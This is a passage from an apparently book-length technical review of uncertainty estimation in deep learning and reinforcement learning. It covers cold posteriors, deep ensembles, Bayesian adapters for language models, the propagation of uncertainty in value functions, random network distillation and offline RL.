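Closer approximations to the posterior may not reliably give better predictions, which makes the extra effort harder to justify. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel and colleagues (2020) sampled networks from the posterior with a careful Markov chain method and averaged their predictions. The averaged predictions were systematically worse than those of a single network trained in the ordinary way. Predictions improved significantly when they used a "cold posterior", which is the posterior raised to the power 1/T, with a temperature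 T below 1, and renormalized.

Cooling shifts probability towards the models that already have the most. If two models have posterior probabilities of 60% and 40%, T = 0.25 raises each to the fourth power, giving about 84% and 16% after rescaling. Cooling only the likelihood, p(D|w), to the same temperature is equivalent to counting every training example four times. As T approaches zero, only the best model remains, which is roughly what ordinary training is meant to find. Wenzel and colleagues therefore improved their predictions by moving away from the Bayesian posterior, and they asked what use a more accurate approximation would be if the true posterior predicts poorly.

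A year later, *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov et al., 2021) came much closer to the true posterior by using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method treats the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape where more probable settings lie lower. The program gives the ball a random push, follows its path and uses its final position as the next sample. Each step of the path used the whole training set, and the work ran on hundreds of TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips. Few developers have that much computing power, so the study is mainly a reference for judging methods that need less. Predictions averaged over the samples beat both ordinary training and deep ensembles on data similar to the training set, and the researchers found little evidence of a cold posterior effect once they turned off data augmentation.

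Sommer and Rügamer (2026) review this and later work in *The Time for Sampling Is Now!* and attribute much of the effect to data augmentation and to the choice of likelihood, the formula for how probable the recorded labels are under a given network. Data augmentation adds altered copies of each training image, such as crops and mirror images. The copies carry some extra information but are not independent examples, and the usual formula for the posterior cannot count them correctly. The standard likelihood can allow for more label noise than a clean dataset contains, and cooling compensates for this.

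The way people build datasets can have the same result. Suppose they keep a photograph only if three labellers agree on what it shows. If each independently chooses "cat" with probability p, all three do so with probability p³. One recorded label should then count as three, which corresponds to T = 1/3. Aitchison proposed this explanation, but *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that it accounts for only part of the effect. There may be no single cause, since *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of these three factors on its own. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) gives a more general condition, which is that cooling helps only if the original posterior was underfitting, meaning that it gave too much probability to networks that fit the data poorly.

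The cold posterior effect is therefore weaker evidence against Bayesian inference than it first seemed, but it remains a practical problem. Engineers could choose the temperature T by testing the robot arm's policy on held-out demonstrations. But a lower temperature also makes the sampled models more alike, and because the held-out demonstrations contain no wine glasses, engineers cannot use them to check whether the models will disagree enough when the arm encounters one.

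Izmailov and colleagues also found that near-exact sampling gave surprisingly poor predictions under distribution shift, for example when noise or blur corrupted the test images. Their follow-up paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), explains why. Suppose one corner of the robot's camera image is black in every demonstration. The weights on those pixels never affect the network's output during training, so the data provide no information about them and the posterior leaves them as random as the prior made them. If a lamp later lights up that corner, these random weights distort the predictions. Ordinary training usually includes a penalty that shrinks unused weights towards zero, so the light has less effect. The distortion differs from one sampled network to the next, so it may correctly increase the measured disagreement between them even as it makes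 their averaged prediction worse.

### Larger networks and vanishing disagreement

A developer with the resources for an ensemble of five networks could instead train one larger network. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan et al., 2022) compared the two options on image classification. A single larger network could match an ensemble's accuracy, and it also provided the better uncertainty estimates and robustness to distribution shift that people had credited to ensembles in particular. Disagreement among an ensemble's members did not meaningfully help it detect unfamiliar images. For a company that already plans to train the largest network it can afford, these results are a strong reason not to build an ensemble.

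Disagreement may also shrink as networks grow. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) found that measured epistemic uncertainty collapsed in wider models, from simple networks up to modern vision models, and suggested that a large network may behave like an ensemble of smaller ones. Suppose half of all small networks trained on the mug demonstrations are certain that the arm should grasp a wine glass by the stem, and half are certain it should grasp the rim. Two small networks picked at random will disagree half the time. But two ensembles of 100 small networks each will nearly agree, because each ensemble's average will usually be within about five percentage points of 50/50. The total uncertainty is still close to 1 bit, but the entropy formula counts almost all of it as aleatoric, as if more data would not help.

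Kirsch suggests that a wide network behaves like an average of many smaller networks inside it, so an ensemble of wide networks is in effect an ensemble of ensembles. As evidence, he split large models into diverse sub-models and recovered some of the missing uncertainty. If this explanation is right, an alarm based on ensemble disagreement could stop responding to wine glasses when an engineer moves to a larger policy, even though the larger policy has learned no more about them.

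Theory predicts the opposite trend, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, illustrate this with Bayesian linear regression, where the exact answer is available. With k uncorrelated input features and n examples, the average epistemic variance is

k / (1/σ₀² + n/σ²)

where σ₀² is the prior variance of each coefficient and σ² is the variance of the noise. If both are 1 and there are 99 examples, ten features give a variance of 0.1 and fifty give 0.5. With fifty features and 999 examples, the variance falls to 0.05. Uncertainty should rise with the size of the model and fall with the amount of data.

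The researchers then trained ensembles of ten networks on three image datasets, varying the hidden layers from 128 and 64 units to 2,048 and 1,024, all tiny by current standards. Moving to a smaller network should have lowered the measured uncertainty, but it never did on handwritten digits and did so in only 15% to 17% of comparisons on the other two datasets. More data usually reduced the uncertainty, but on one dataset, CIFAR-10, it did so in only 42% of comparisons. Fellaji and colleagues argue that these failures occur because ensembles approximate the posterior poorly, since with the exact posterior, more data would reduce uncertainty on average. They don't know why the uncertainty collapses as networks grow.

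The members of an ensemble can also agree for reasons unrelated to size. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) studied graph neural networks, which make predictions about connected items, such as traffic speeds on a road map, by repeatedly combining information from neighbouring points. In well-known vision tests, ensembles gave about 20% more probability to the correct answers than a single network did. For graph networks, the gain was below 1% in classification and typically about 5% when predicting quantities. On shifted data, where errors increased, the gain stayed below 3%.

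On the road map, the ensemble predicted speeds more accurately than a constant guess, but its uncertainty was so low that it scored far worse on likelihood (a loss of 2.39 against 1.37, where lower is better). Averaging the members' weights into one network generally made it worse than a single member, which suggests that the members had reached different weights that computed almost the same function. Vieira and colleagues attribute this agreement to smoothing. All members match the known speeds, and their predictions change little from one point to the next, so they can't differ much in between. The result may not carry over to most robot policies, which have a different structure, but it undermines the assumption that different random starting weights are enough to produce disagreement on unfamiliar inputs.

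### Nothing to score the estimate against

These problems are harder to fix because developers can't measure the error in an epistemic uncertainty estimate. They can check a prediction against what happens, but they can't observe how uncertain the model should have been, because that depends on the prior.

Bayes' rule can give different amounts of uncertainty from the same data, depending on the prior. Suppose two engineers estimate the submersible's chance of turning right successfully after it has done so once. The first starts with a uniform prior and ends up with an average of 67% and a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. The second starts with a prior equivalent to having seen ten successes and ten failures, and ends up with an average of 52% and a standard deviation of 11 points. Both have applied the rule correctly. Further dives will reveal the true chance of success, but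 they cannot show whether 24 or 11 was the right amount of uncertainty after one dive.

For this reason, Fellaji and colleagues consider any single score for epistemic uncertainty questionable and test only whether it moves in the right direction. They also showed how easily a training choice can change the score. They made each member of an ensemble slightly favour a different class, as if its training data contained one fake example of that class for every twenty real ones. On handwritten digits, the average epistemic uncertainty rose more than seventeenfold, from 0.014 to 0.245. The change restored the expected trends with model size and data, but the ensemble became slightly worse at using its uncertainty to tell digits from pictures of clothing (down from 88% to 86%, where 50% is chance). On CIFAR-10, uncertainty rose fivefold and the detection of unfamiliar images improved from 69%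 to 74%.

Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, such as detecting unfamiliar inputs or predicting mistakes, and methods can rank differently from one test to another. In the same experiments, one variant of dropout was the best of five methods at detecting unfamiliar images on one dataset (85%) and the worst on another (59%). A developer can't easily tell in advance whether a method will do well or poorly on a new robot policy.

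### The case for sampling

Sommer and Rügamer think the field has given up on sampling too early. They argue that sampling is considered slow because older methods took 10 or 100 times as long as ordinary training. Newer methods first train a network normally and then start sampling from the trained weights, which roughly doubles the total time. On a small regression problem, one such run with 1,000 samples predicted as well as an ensemble of 35 networks that took longer to train.

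They cite recent studies of larger networks as evidence. Log-likelihood in the table is the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer.

| Network and data | Sampled parameters | Measure | Comparison method | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Log-likelihood (higher is better) | −0.30 (ensemble) | −0.26 |
| | | Accuracy | 90% | 91% |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | Log-likelihood (higher is better) | −0.99 (ensemble) | −0.77 |
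| | | Accuracy | 77% | 77% |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Log-likelihood (higher is better) | −0.56 (weight averaging) | −0.31 |
| | | Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3 language model | 218 million of 8 billion | Out-of-distribution detection (higher is better) | 0.80 (ordinary training) | 0.95 |
| | | Loss on English text (lower is better) | 4.20 | 4.40 |

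The gains from sampling vary by network. For the vision transformer, sampling gave the correct answers about 25% more probability than an ensemble did, with no change in accuracy. For ResNet-18, the difference was only about 4%.

Sampling made the language model better at detecting unfamiliar text but worse at predicting English text. The detection score is the probability that the model is more uncertain about a randomly chosen unfamiliar text than about a randomly chosen familiar one. Sampling raised it from 0.80 to 0.95, which would be very useful for an alarm. But the loss on English text rose by 0.2, which means the model gave each correct word or word fragment about 18% less probability on average (assuming the usual natural logarithms). A developer who cares mainly about ordinary performance would probably reject that trade-off. The comparison was with a single trained model, so it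 doesn't show whether an ensemble would have done as well.

Sommer and Rügamer concede that running the sampled networks is now the main bottleneck. Every stored sample needs its own pass, and they estimate that predictions can take up to 1,000 times as long as with an ordinary network, even when ten processor cores share the work. At that rate, a policy that normally decides in a tenth of a second would need 100 seconds. They propose compressing the samples into a smaller set, but present this as future research. They also accept that nobody can guarantee a sampler has explored the posterior properly.

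Sommer and Rügamer acknowledge that sampling billions of parameters is infeasible for most practitioners. They reply that the same is true of ordinary training at that scale, and that a company able to train a model like GPT-5 could also store several copies of it. This is a fair answer about storage, but it doesn't show that the copies would be worth the money, which could instead go toward a larger model or more data. They also say that the benefits of epistemic uncertainty for open-ended text are still unclear. They see a stronger case where a language model chooses from a fixed set of answers, and recommend sampling only a small part of a large model.

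Other researchers have reduced the computation needed for prediction by accepting a simpler posterior. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wieczorek, de Andrade et al., 2026) starts from a network whose weights each have a mean and a variance, which newer optimisers can learn with little more computation than ordinary training. The method calculates how these variances affect each layer's output, so it replaces many sampled passes with a single pass that takes two to three times the computation of a normal one.

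One experiment measured the share of images a network could classify with a 1% error rate if it declined the most uncertain ones. Using an approximate posterior instead of the mean weights alone raised that share from 53% to 57% on CIFAR-100, but only from 23.7% to 23.8% on the larger ImageNet dataset. The approximation treats all weights as independent, which limits computation but discards much of the posterior's structure.

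### Bayesian adapters

Bayesian methods have reached much larger language models by treating only a small part of the model as uncertain. Low-rank adaptation, a common way to fine-tune a model, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition called an adapter. For a layer with a 5,120 × 5,120 weight matrix, the adapter is the product of a 5,120 × 8 matrix B and an 8 × 5,120 matrix A, which together have 81,920 trainable numbers, compared with about 26 million in the full matrix.

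*Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) introduces ScalaBL, a method that places eight more numbers between A and B and learns a mean and a spread for each. ScalaBL runs the model ten times, drawing these numbers at random each time, and averages the predictions. On Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, it adds only 2,064 trainable values to ordinary fine-tuning, while an earlier Bayesian method, BLoB, adds about 5 million.

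In experiments with a 32-billion-parameter model on a single 80 GB GPU, only the Laplace approximation ran out of memory, even with the model's weights compressed to 8 bits and one question processed at a time. Dropout, BLoB and an ensemble of three adapters all fitted. The three adapters take up about 0.12 GB in total, compared with 64 GB for the model at 16 bits, so memory is no longer an obstacle to this kind of ensemble, though each adapter still needs its own pass through the whole model.

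The table shows calibration error on six multiple-choice tests, in percentage points. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so a model that is 90% confident and right 80% of the time has an error of 10.

| Test | Ordinary, 7 billion | ScalaBL, 7 billion | Ordinary, 32 billion | ScalaBL, 32 billion | Ensemble, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 20.1 | 8.9 | 12.9 | 10.9 | 11.2 |
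| Winogrande, medium | 16.1 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.1 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.4 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| BoolQ | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

With the smaller model, ScalaBL cut the calibration error of ordinary fine-tuning by about half or more on every test. With the larger model, ordinary fine-tuning was already much better calibrated. ScalaBL improved on it by at most two points and was slightly worse on ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA. The simple ensemble was often the best method. Bayesian adapters still helped with confident mistakes, which greatly increase the negative log-likelihood. On the small Winogrande test, ScalaBL reduced this loss for the larger model from 1.08 to 0.65, although accuracy also fell from 86.5% to 84.7%.

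ScalaBL's 2,064 extra values describe 1,032 uncertain numbers, and the method treats the other 32 billion as known. It can represent uncertainty about what the model learned in fine-tuning, but hardly any about gaps in its earlier training.

Samplawski and colleagues tested only the smaller model on unfamiliar questions. After fine-tuning on grade-school science, its calibration error on similar questions was 6.4 points with ordinary training and 2.4 with ScalaBL. On university-level chemistry, the errors were 23 and 17 points. The Bayesian method helped, but the model's confidence was still far from its accuracy on the unfamiliar questions, where a warning would have been most useful.

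## Why is uncertainty about long-term value harder to estimate than uncertainty about a label?

An image classifier trains on labels that people have already supplied, but a critic, the network that estimates future reward, has no such labels. When a robot arm reaches towards a mug, the total reward is known only when the attempt ends, and it depends on everything the policy does until then. If the policy changes during training, the correct value changes too. Uncertainty about value therefore includes uncertainty about every later state the policy might reach, even when the next step is familiar. In Zanger's submersible example, a familiar right turn led to unexplored water.

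### Targets that contain the critic's own errors

Most critics learn by temporal-difference learning. After each step, the algorithm compares the critic's estimate for the action just taken, Q(s,a), with the target

r + γQ(s′,a′)

where r is the reward for that step and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. It then adjusts the network to bring the estimate closer to the target. The agent can learn from every step without waiting for the attempt to end, and many algorithms also reuse steps that older policies recorded.

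However, the second part of the target is itself an estimate. Suppose holding the mug is worth 0.9 but the critic estimates it at 0.6. Reaching for the mug earns no immediate reward, so with γ = 0.99 the target for the reach is 0.594, while the true value is 0.891. The critic can match this target exactly and still be wrong by about 0.3, so a low training error is weak evidence that a critic is accurate.

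Uncertainty can also disappear on its way from one state to another, as Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) show in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a method describes each value by a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and holding the mug is worth 0.6 ± 0.2. If reaching always leads to holding the mug, the value of the reach should be about equally uncertain. But many methods treat the estimate X and its target Y as independent and minimise their expected squared difference, which is

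(μ_X − μ_Y)² + σ_X² + σ_Y²

Adjusting X cannot change σ_Y, so the minimum is at σ_X = 0. The arm's estimated uncertainty about the value of the reach falls to zero, even though its estimated uncertainty about what follows is still, correctly, above zero.

Another weakness of dropout is that copying every training example a thousand times changes neither the average loss nor the spread of the dropout predictions. An agent that relies on this spread therefore can't distinguish one successful grasp from a thousand identical ones.

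### Passing uncertainty backwards

O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, proposed a rule for uncertainty that resembles the one for value:

u(s,a) = ν(s,a) + γ² × the average of u(s′,a′)

Here ν is the variance from not knowing this step's reward or next state, and u is the variance of the estimated total. The discount is squared because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ².

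Suppose the arm reaches for a mug, grasps it and places it on the rack. We know which state follows each action, but not the exact average rewards for grasping and placing. Suppose also that future rewards are not discounted (γ = 1) and that the errors in the two reward estimates are independent. We then calculate the uncertainty in long-term value backwards from the last step.

| Step | Variance for this step | Variance of the total from here | Standard deviation of the total | Sum of the steps' standard deviations |
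|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Grasp | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Reach | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Nothing about the reach itself is uncertain, so an uncertainty estimate that covers only that step would be zero. The value of the reach still has a standard deviation of 0.5, all of it from later steps.

The last column shows a common mistake, which is to add standard deviations instead of variances. Many exploration methods add a bonus to each step's reward, proportional to that step's standard deviation, and the critic then sums the bonuses. In the example, they add up to 0.7 instead of 0.5. Over H equally uncertain steps, the sum is √H times too large. Standard deviations shrink with the square root of the number of trials, so an agent would have to try a 100-step route 100 times as often as an equally uncertain one-step route before the bonuses were equal. O'Donoghue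 and colleagues tested this with a ten-step route that was worth less than a one-step alternative. The agent that used step-by-step bonuses took significantly longer to settle on the better option than the agent that added variances.

They proved that u is never lower than the true posterior variance if rewards are bounded and the agent cannot return to a state within the same episode. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023) later gave a version of the equation that the posterior variance satisfies exactly. Its local term is the variance of the next state's value under the averaged model minus the average variance under the individual models. The entropy formula for separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty uses a similar subtraction.

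For Atari games, O'Donoghue and colleagues added a second output for u to a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns a value for each action. DQN normally explores by taking a random action with a small probability ε and the highest-valued action otherwise, which is called the ε-greedy rule. The new agent instead added random noise to each value in proportion to √u and took the action with the highest result. This improved scores in 51 of 57 games and slowed the program by about 10%. A version that accumulated uncertainty over 150 steps at a time raised the median score from 79% to 126% of a human expert's.

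O'Donoghue and colleagues call the Atari version a heuristic because it breaks the conditions of their proof. Agents can revisit states in these games, the policy keeps changing, and the program only approximates ν. The network also learns u from its own estimates of u for later states, so the estimated uncertainty can be wrong in the same way as the estimated value.

### Ensembles with built-in disagreement

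An ensemble can pass uncertainty backwards without a separate equation if each member learns from its own targets. Suppose one critic values holding the mug at 0.8 and another at 0.4. Their targets for the reach are then 0.79 and 0.40, so most of the disagreement carries over. Bootstrapped DQN works this way, and Osband and colleagues added a fixed random function, which they call a prior, to each member:

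1. The program creates K networks with different random starting weights and gives each a second random network, whose weights never change. A member's prediction is the sum of its two networks' outputs.
2. At the start of each episode, the program picks one member at random. The agent takes the actions that this member values most until the episode ends.
3. The program offers each recorded step to every member, which includes it in its training data with a probability of 50%. (This resampling resembles the bootstrap in statistics, hence the name.)
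4. Each member trains its adjustable network by temporal-difference learning, using its own prediction for the next state in the target.

The fixed networks are important when rewards are rare, because if an agent has seen only zeros, all the members of an ordinary ensemble may predict zero everywhere, including in places the agent has never been. If a member's fixed network outputs 0.4 in a familiar state, its trainable network must learn −0.4 to bring their sum to zero. In an unfamiliar state, the fixed network might output 0.7 while the trainable one still outputs about −0.4, for a total of 0.3. Another member may predict −0.2 there. When the program picks the member with the higher prediction, the agent heads for that state. It follows the same member for a whole episode so that it can carry out a plan with many steps. Switching members at each step would often interrupt the plan.

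Osband and colleagues tested the method on a harder version of the submersible's grid. Each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, where N is the number of rows, and only an unbroken series of right moves earns the reward of 1. Every other route earns zero or less, so the agent learns early to go left. Random exploration still needs on the order of 2^N episodes. An ensemble of 20 networks with fixed priors solved grids of up to 60 rows, and the number of episodes grew roughly with N³. Doubling the depth from 30 to 60 rows multiplies the episodes by about eight, compared with about a billion for random exploration. Ensembles without priors did better than ε-greedy but failed on the larger grids, as did ensembles whose training pulled the weights back towards their random starting values.

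The priors also helped in a task where an agent must swing up a hanging pole and balance it, with a penalty for moving the cart. Of the four methods, only the ensemble with priors ever earned a positive reward. In Gaussian linear models, a version of the procedure draws exact samples from the posterior, but that guarantee does not extend to deep networks.

### When the prior leaks into the reward

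Epistemic neural networks generalise this design. They take a random index z as an extra input and add a fixed function g(x,z) to a trainable function f(x,z). Different values of z give different predictions, whose spread represents epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble is the special case in which z selects a member. Some versions, called epinets, can match Bootstrapped DQN with much less computation.

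Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, identify a problem with training such networks by temporal differences. If the critic's prediction is f + g, the difference between target and prediction is

r + γ[f(s′,a′) + g(s′,a′)] − [f(s,a) + g(s,a)]

Only f can change, so the terms can be regrouped as

[r + γg(s′,a′) − g(s,a)] + γf(s′,a′) − f(s,a)

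This is ordinary temporal-difference learning for f, except that the expression in the first brackets replaces the reward. Suppose the real reward is 0, γ is 0.99, and g is 0.5 for the current action and −0.3 for the next one. The trainable network then learns from a reward of about −0.8. If f is accurate at every step, the extra terms cancel along a whole route except for the first, −g(s,a), and adding g back gives the correct value. In practice, g is unrelated to the task, so it acts as noise in the targets, and training spreads the resulting errors from state to state.

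Diaz-Bone and colleagues call this a failure to propagate uncertainty and describe two others, in estimation and optimisation. The estimation failure appeared in a simple curve-fitting test, where both an ensemble and an epistemic network with an ordinary random network as its prior became too certain in the gaps between groups of data points. The random network was almost a straight line, so the trainable network could cancel it in the gaps as well as at the data. The optimisation failure occurs because the places worth visiting keep changing as an agent explores, and its networks gradually lose the ability to adapt. In a simple maze, a growing share of their units became inactive and exploration eventually stalled.

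Their algorithm, DEVOTE, has a remedy for each failure. For estimation, it builds the prior from random cosine waves, with a length scale that sets how quickly the prior varies. The prior's values have a correlation of 0.61 at a distance of one length scale and only 0.01 at three, so data in one place reveal little about the prior far away.

For propagation, DEVOTE divides the critic into three networks. The first learns value from the real reward alone. The second learns to output −g on recorded actions, so its output plus g is close to zero where data are plentiful and usually further from zero elsewhere. The third adds up the absolute size of this remainder over future steps, so positive and negative remainders don't cancel. A separate exploration policy maximises the estimated value plus this total. For optimisation, DEVOTE periodically mixes fresh random weights into the exploration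 policy and the third network.

The researchers compared DEVOTE with four other methods in simulation, running each five times. In three tasks without rewards, they measured how much of the environment the agent reached. DEVOTE covered the most in a spiral maze and with a running robot, and matched the best alternative on a 50 × 50 version of the submersible's grid. It also earned the highest return in two tasks with rewards, in which a four-legged robot moved through a maze and another robot had to lift an object and take it to a target.

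The other methods were inconsistent. An ensemble with random priors did well in the maze but helped little on the other two reward-free tasks. One of these was the grid, and Osband and colleagues had solved a similar grid with such an ensemble. Their version had a reward and used a different learning algorithm, so the results don't conflict, but they suggest that success depends heavily on such details. The usefulness of DEVOTE's components also varied by task. All five tasks gave the agent compact measurements such as positions and speeds. Diaz-Bone and colleagues acknowledge that their prior, which assumes that nearby inputs have similar values, may be less suitable for images, which most generalist robot policies use.

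### Learning from other agents' data

Agents can also perform worse when trained as an ensemble. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) compared groups of ten agents, which took turns acting and shared all their data, with single agents trained on the same total amount of data. Individual group members did worse than the single agents in most of 55 Atari games and in three of four simulated movement tasks from the MuJoCo benchmark.

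Having the ten members vote on each action in Atari, or average their actions in MuJoCo, often made up for their weaker individual performance. Earlier studies usually reported only the combined scores, which is partly why researchers had overlooked the problem. In most games where voting beat the single agent, the individual members were significantly worse than that agent, so the gain came mainly from voting, which has little to do with exploration.

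Lin and colleagues traced the loss to how little of each member's training data came from its own actions. They trained two agents on identical batches of data, with one agent controlling 90% of the episodes and the other 10%. The agent that acted less often performed much worse, and because the data was the same, the gap could only come from which agent had produced it. A likely reason is that acting exposes a critic's mistakes. If the critic controlling an arm overrates gripping a mug by its base, the arm will try this grip, drop the mug and record the result. If other critics choose the actions, the arm may never test the mistaken value.

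The obvious remedies only partly worked. Storing more past data helped in some of the movement tasks but made little difference in the Atari games tested. Smaller ensembles and more shared layers improved the individual members, but the members became more alike and voting helped less. Training each member to predict the other members' value functions as a side task worked better, and reduced the loss in both Atari and MuJoCo. Diverse exploration may still help, since the members of the ten-agent groups did better than the agent that controlled 10% of the episodes in the two-agent test, probably because ten different policies had visited a wider range of states.

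### Do novelty bonuses help in other games?

Novelty bonuses became popular largely because of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player has to climb ladders, avoid a creature and fetch a key before leaving the first room. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), an agent with a bonus for rarely seen screens visited 15 rooms in 50 million frames, while the same agent without the bonus visited two. Both agents also learned partly from the total reward of complete episodes. O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that learning this way greatly improves DQN for reasons unrelated to exploration, which makes scores hard to compare between papers.

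*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga et al., 2019) removed such differences by giving every method the same learning algorithm and amount of experience. Newer bonuses then had little or no advantage over older ones on Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers tuned each method on that game, then tested it on others that are hard to explore. On five of six hard-exploration games, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy, and scores stayed well below human level. Tuning on each game separately might have helped, but a developer with a new task wants a method that works without it.

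O'Donoghue and colleagues tested agents on the full set of 57 games, most of which are easier to explore. Adding a step-by-step bonus to DQN left the median score about the same, at 77% of the human level compared with 79% without it, though the number of games with superhuman scores rose from 21 to 24. Agent57 did much better with a novelty bonus, but it also learned how much to explore in each game and trained for far longer. A bonus can be valuable as part of a carefully built agent, but these comparisons give little reason to expect a large gain from adding one to an ordinary agent.

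In *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026) observe that most researchers still use simple rules such as ε-greedy, and suggest that the alternatives are too much trouble. Bootstrapped DQN requires a developer to replace the learning algorithm and make several further choices, such as how often to switch between ensemble members. Reward bonuses are easier to add, but an agent receives one only after reaching a new state, so the bonus encourages it to return there but not to make the first visit.

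### What random network distillation measures

Random network distillation measures novelty as the squared error (u − g)², where u is a network trained to copy g, a fixed random network. It was long unclear whether this error had any precise connection to uncertainty. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that, in an idealised limit, it measures the same thing as the variance of an ensemble.

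The proof considers infinitely wide networks, for which training has a simple formula. If a network starts as the function f₀ and trains on inputs X with labels Y, its final prediction for a new input x is

f₀(x) + W(x)[Y − f₀(X)]

W(x) depends on the network's architecture and on the positions of x and X, but not on the labels or the random starting weights. Now take two members of an ensemble, A and B, and subtract their predictions. The labels cancel, leaving

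A₀(x) − B₀(x) − W(x)[A₀(X) − B₀(X)]

In random network distillation, the labels are g(X). Subtracting g(x) from the copying network's prediction gives

u₀(x) − g(x) − W(x)[u₀(X) − g(X)]

The two expressions have the same form, and all four starting functions are random draws of the same kind, so the copying error behaves like the difference between two ensemble members. The difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one, so half the squared error equals the ensemble variance on average. If the ensemble's variance for a wine glass is 0.04, the expected squared error is 0.08. A pair of K-output networks estimates this variance as reliably as the sample variance of K + 1 separate networks. Zanger and colleagues also found a different choice of g that makes the errors match the exact Bayesian posterior of an infinitely wide network.

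In a small experiment with ten training points, the mismatch between the two measures shrank sharply as the networks became wider. But unlike networks used in practice, an infinitely wide network of this kind does not learn new features, such as a way to represent glass, and its outputs behave as if they came from separate networks, even when they share layers. The proof also assumes that training uses all the data at once and that the dataset never changes, whereas an exploring agent constantly changes its own data. And the result is only as useful as ensemble variance, which can collapse in large networks.

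Because the labels cancel in this limit, the uncertainty depends on where the data are but not on the rewards the agent received there. A robot arm would get the same signal from an unfamiliar wine glass as from an equally unfamiliar pattern on the wall, although only the glass affects its task. The error is also computed for one state at a time, so the agent still needs a way to add it up over future steps.

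*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) builds this addition into the training. It uses temporal-difference learning to train u with an artificial reward of g(s,a) − γg(s′,a′). This is the expression that leaked into the targets in DEVOTE's derivation, with its sign reversed. The correct value function for this reward is g, so u can recover g if the data cover what the policy will do. If the policy's third action is missing from the data and the error there is 1, then with γ = 0.7 the error is 0.7 at the second step and 0.49 at the first, even though the data cover both steps. The agent can therefore detect a gap in its data before reaching it. For infinitely wide networks, the squared error again equals an ensemble's variance, this time for long-term value. In grid-world tests where agents had to decline tasks they could not perform, the method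 did about as well as large ensembles.

Wahab and colleagues use the same artificial reward for exploration. They train several such networks and add the largest error to the value of each action, so an action can look attractive before the agent has tried it. They update only one of these networks at each step, so training takes about twice the computation of an ordinary DQN agent. On several classic exploration problems, this agent beat both Bootstrapped DQN and random network distillation. The bonus is supposed to shrink to zero as the agent gathers data, but Wahab and colleagues note that temporal-difference learning with neural networks can get stuck or diverge. The error would then stay large no matter how much data the agent collected.

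## Why did learning from fixed data turn to simpler forms of caution?

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed dataset. A company could use it to improve a robot's policy from years of logs, without having a partly trained robot practise in people's kitchens. The policy has to avoid actions that the data barely cover, so estimates of epistemic uncertainty should be especially useful. But the most reliable general-purpose methods mostly follow simpler rules, such as staying close to the recorded actions.

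### Errors that no trial corrects

A critic learns from recorded states and actions, but its target, r + γQ(s′,a′), uses an action a′ chosen by the policy being trained, and that action may not appear in the dataset. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this one of the largest obstacles to learning values from fixed data. Training also moves the policy towards the actions with the highest estimated values, so it favours those the critic overestimates most.

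Suppose the arm could grasp a mug in 100 ways that nobody recorded, each with a true value of 0.5, and the critic's errors are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 100 estimates will be about 0.75 on average, so the policy will usually choose that grasp over a recorded one whose true value is 0.7. In ordinary reinforcement learning, trying the grasp would correct the estimate, but with fixed data the 0.75 stays in the targets for earlier steps and inflates their values too.

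Levine and colleagues show that when soft actor-critic learned from fixed data for a simulated running robot, its performance first improved and then fell sharply as training continued. A larger dataset generally did not prevent the fall, so the cause was not ordinary overfitting. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) compares soft actor-critic with behaviour cloning on D4RL, a standard collection of datasets from simulated robots, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. Across 18 locomotion datasets, soft actor-critic averaged 16 and behaviour cloning 50. On data from an expert at hopping, soft actor-critic scored 0.7 and behaviour cloning 108.

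More data may not help if whoever collected it avoided certain actions. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) gives the example of a machine that gradually wears out. If the operator always replaces it early, even a long log will contain almost no record of how it behaves later.

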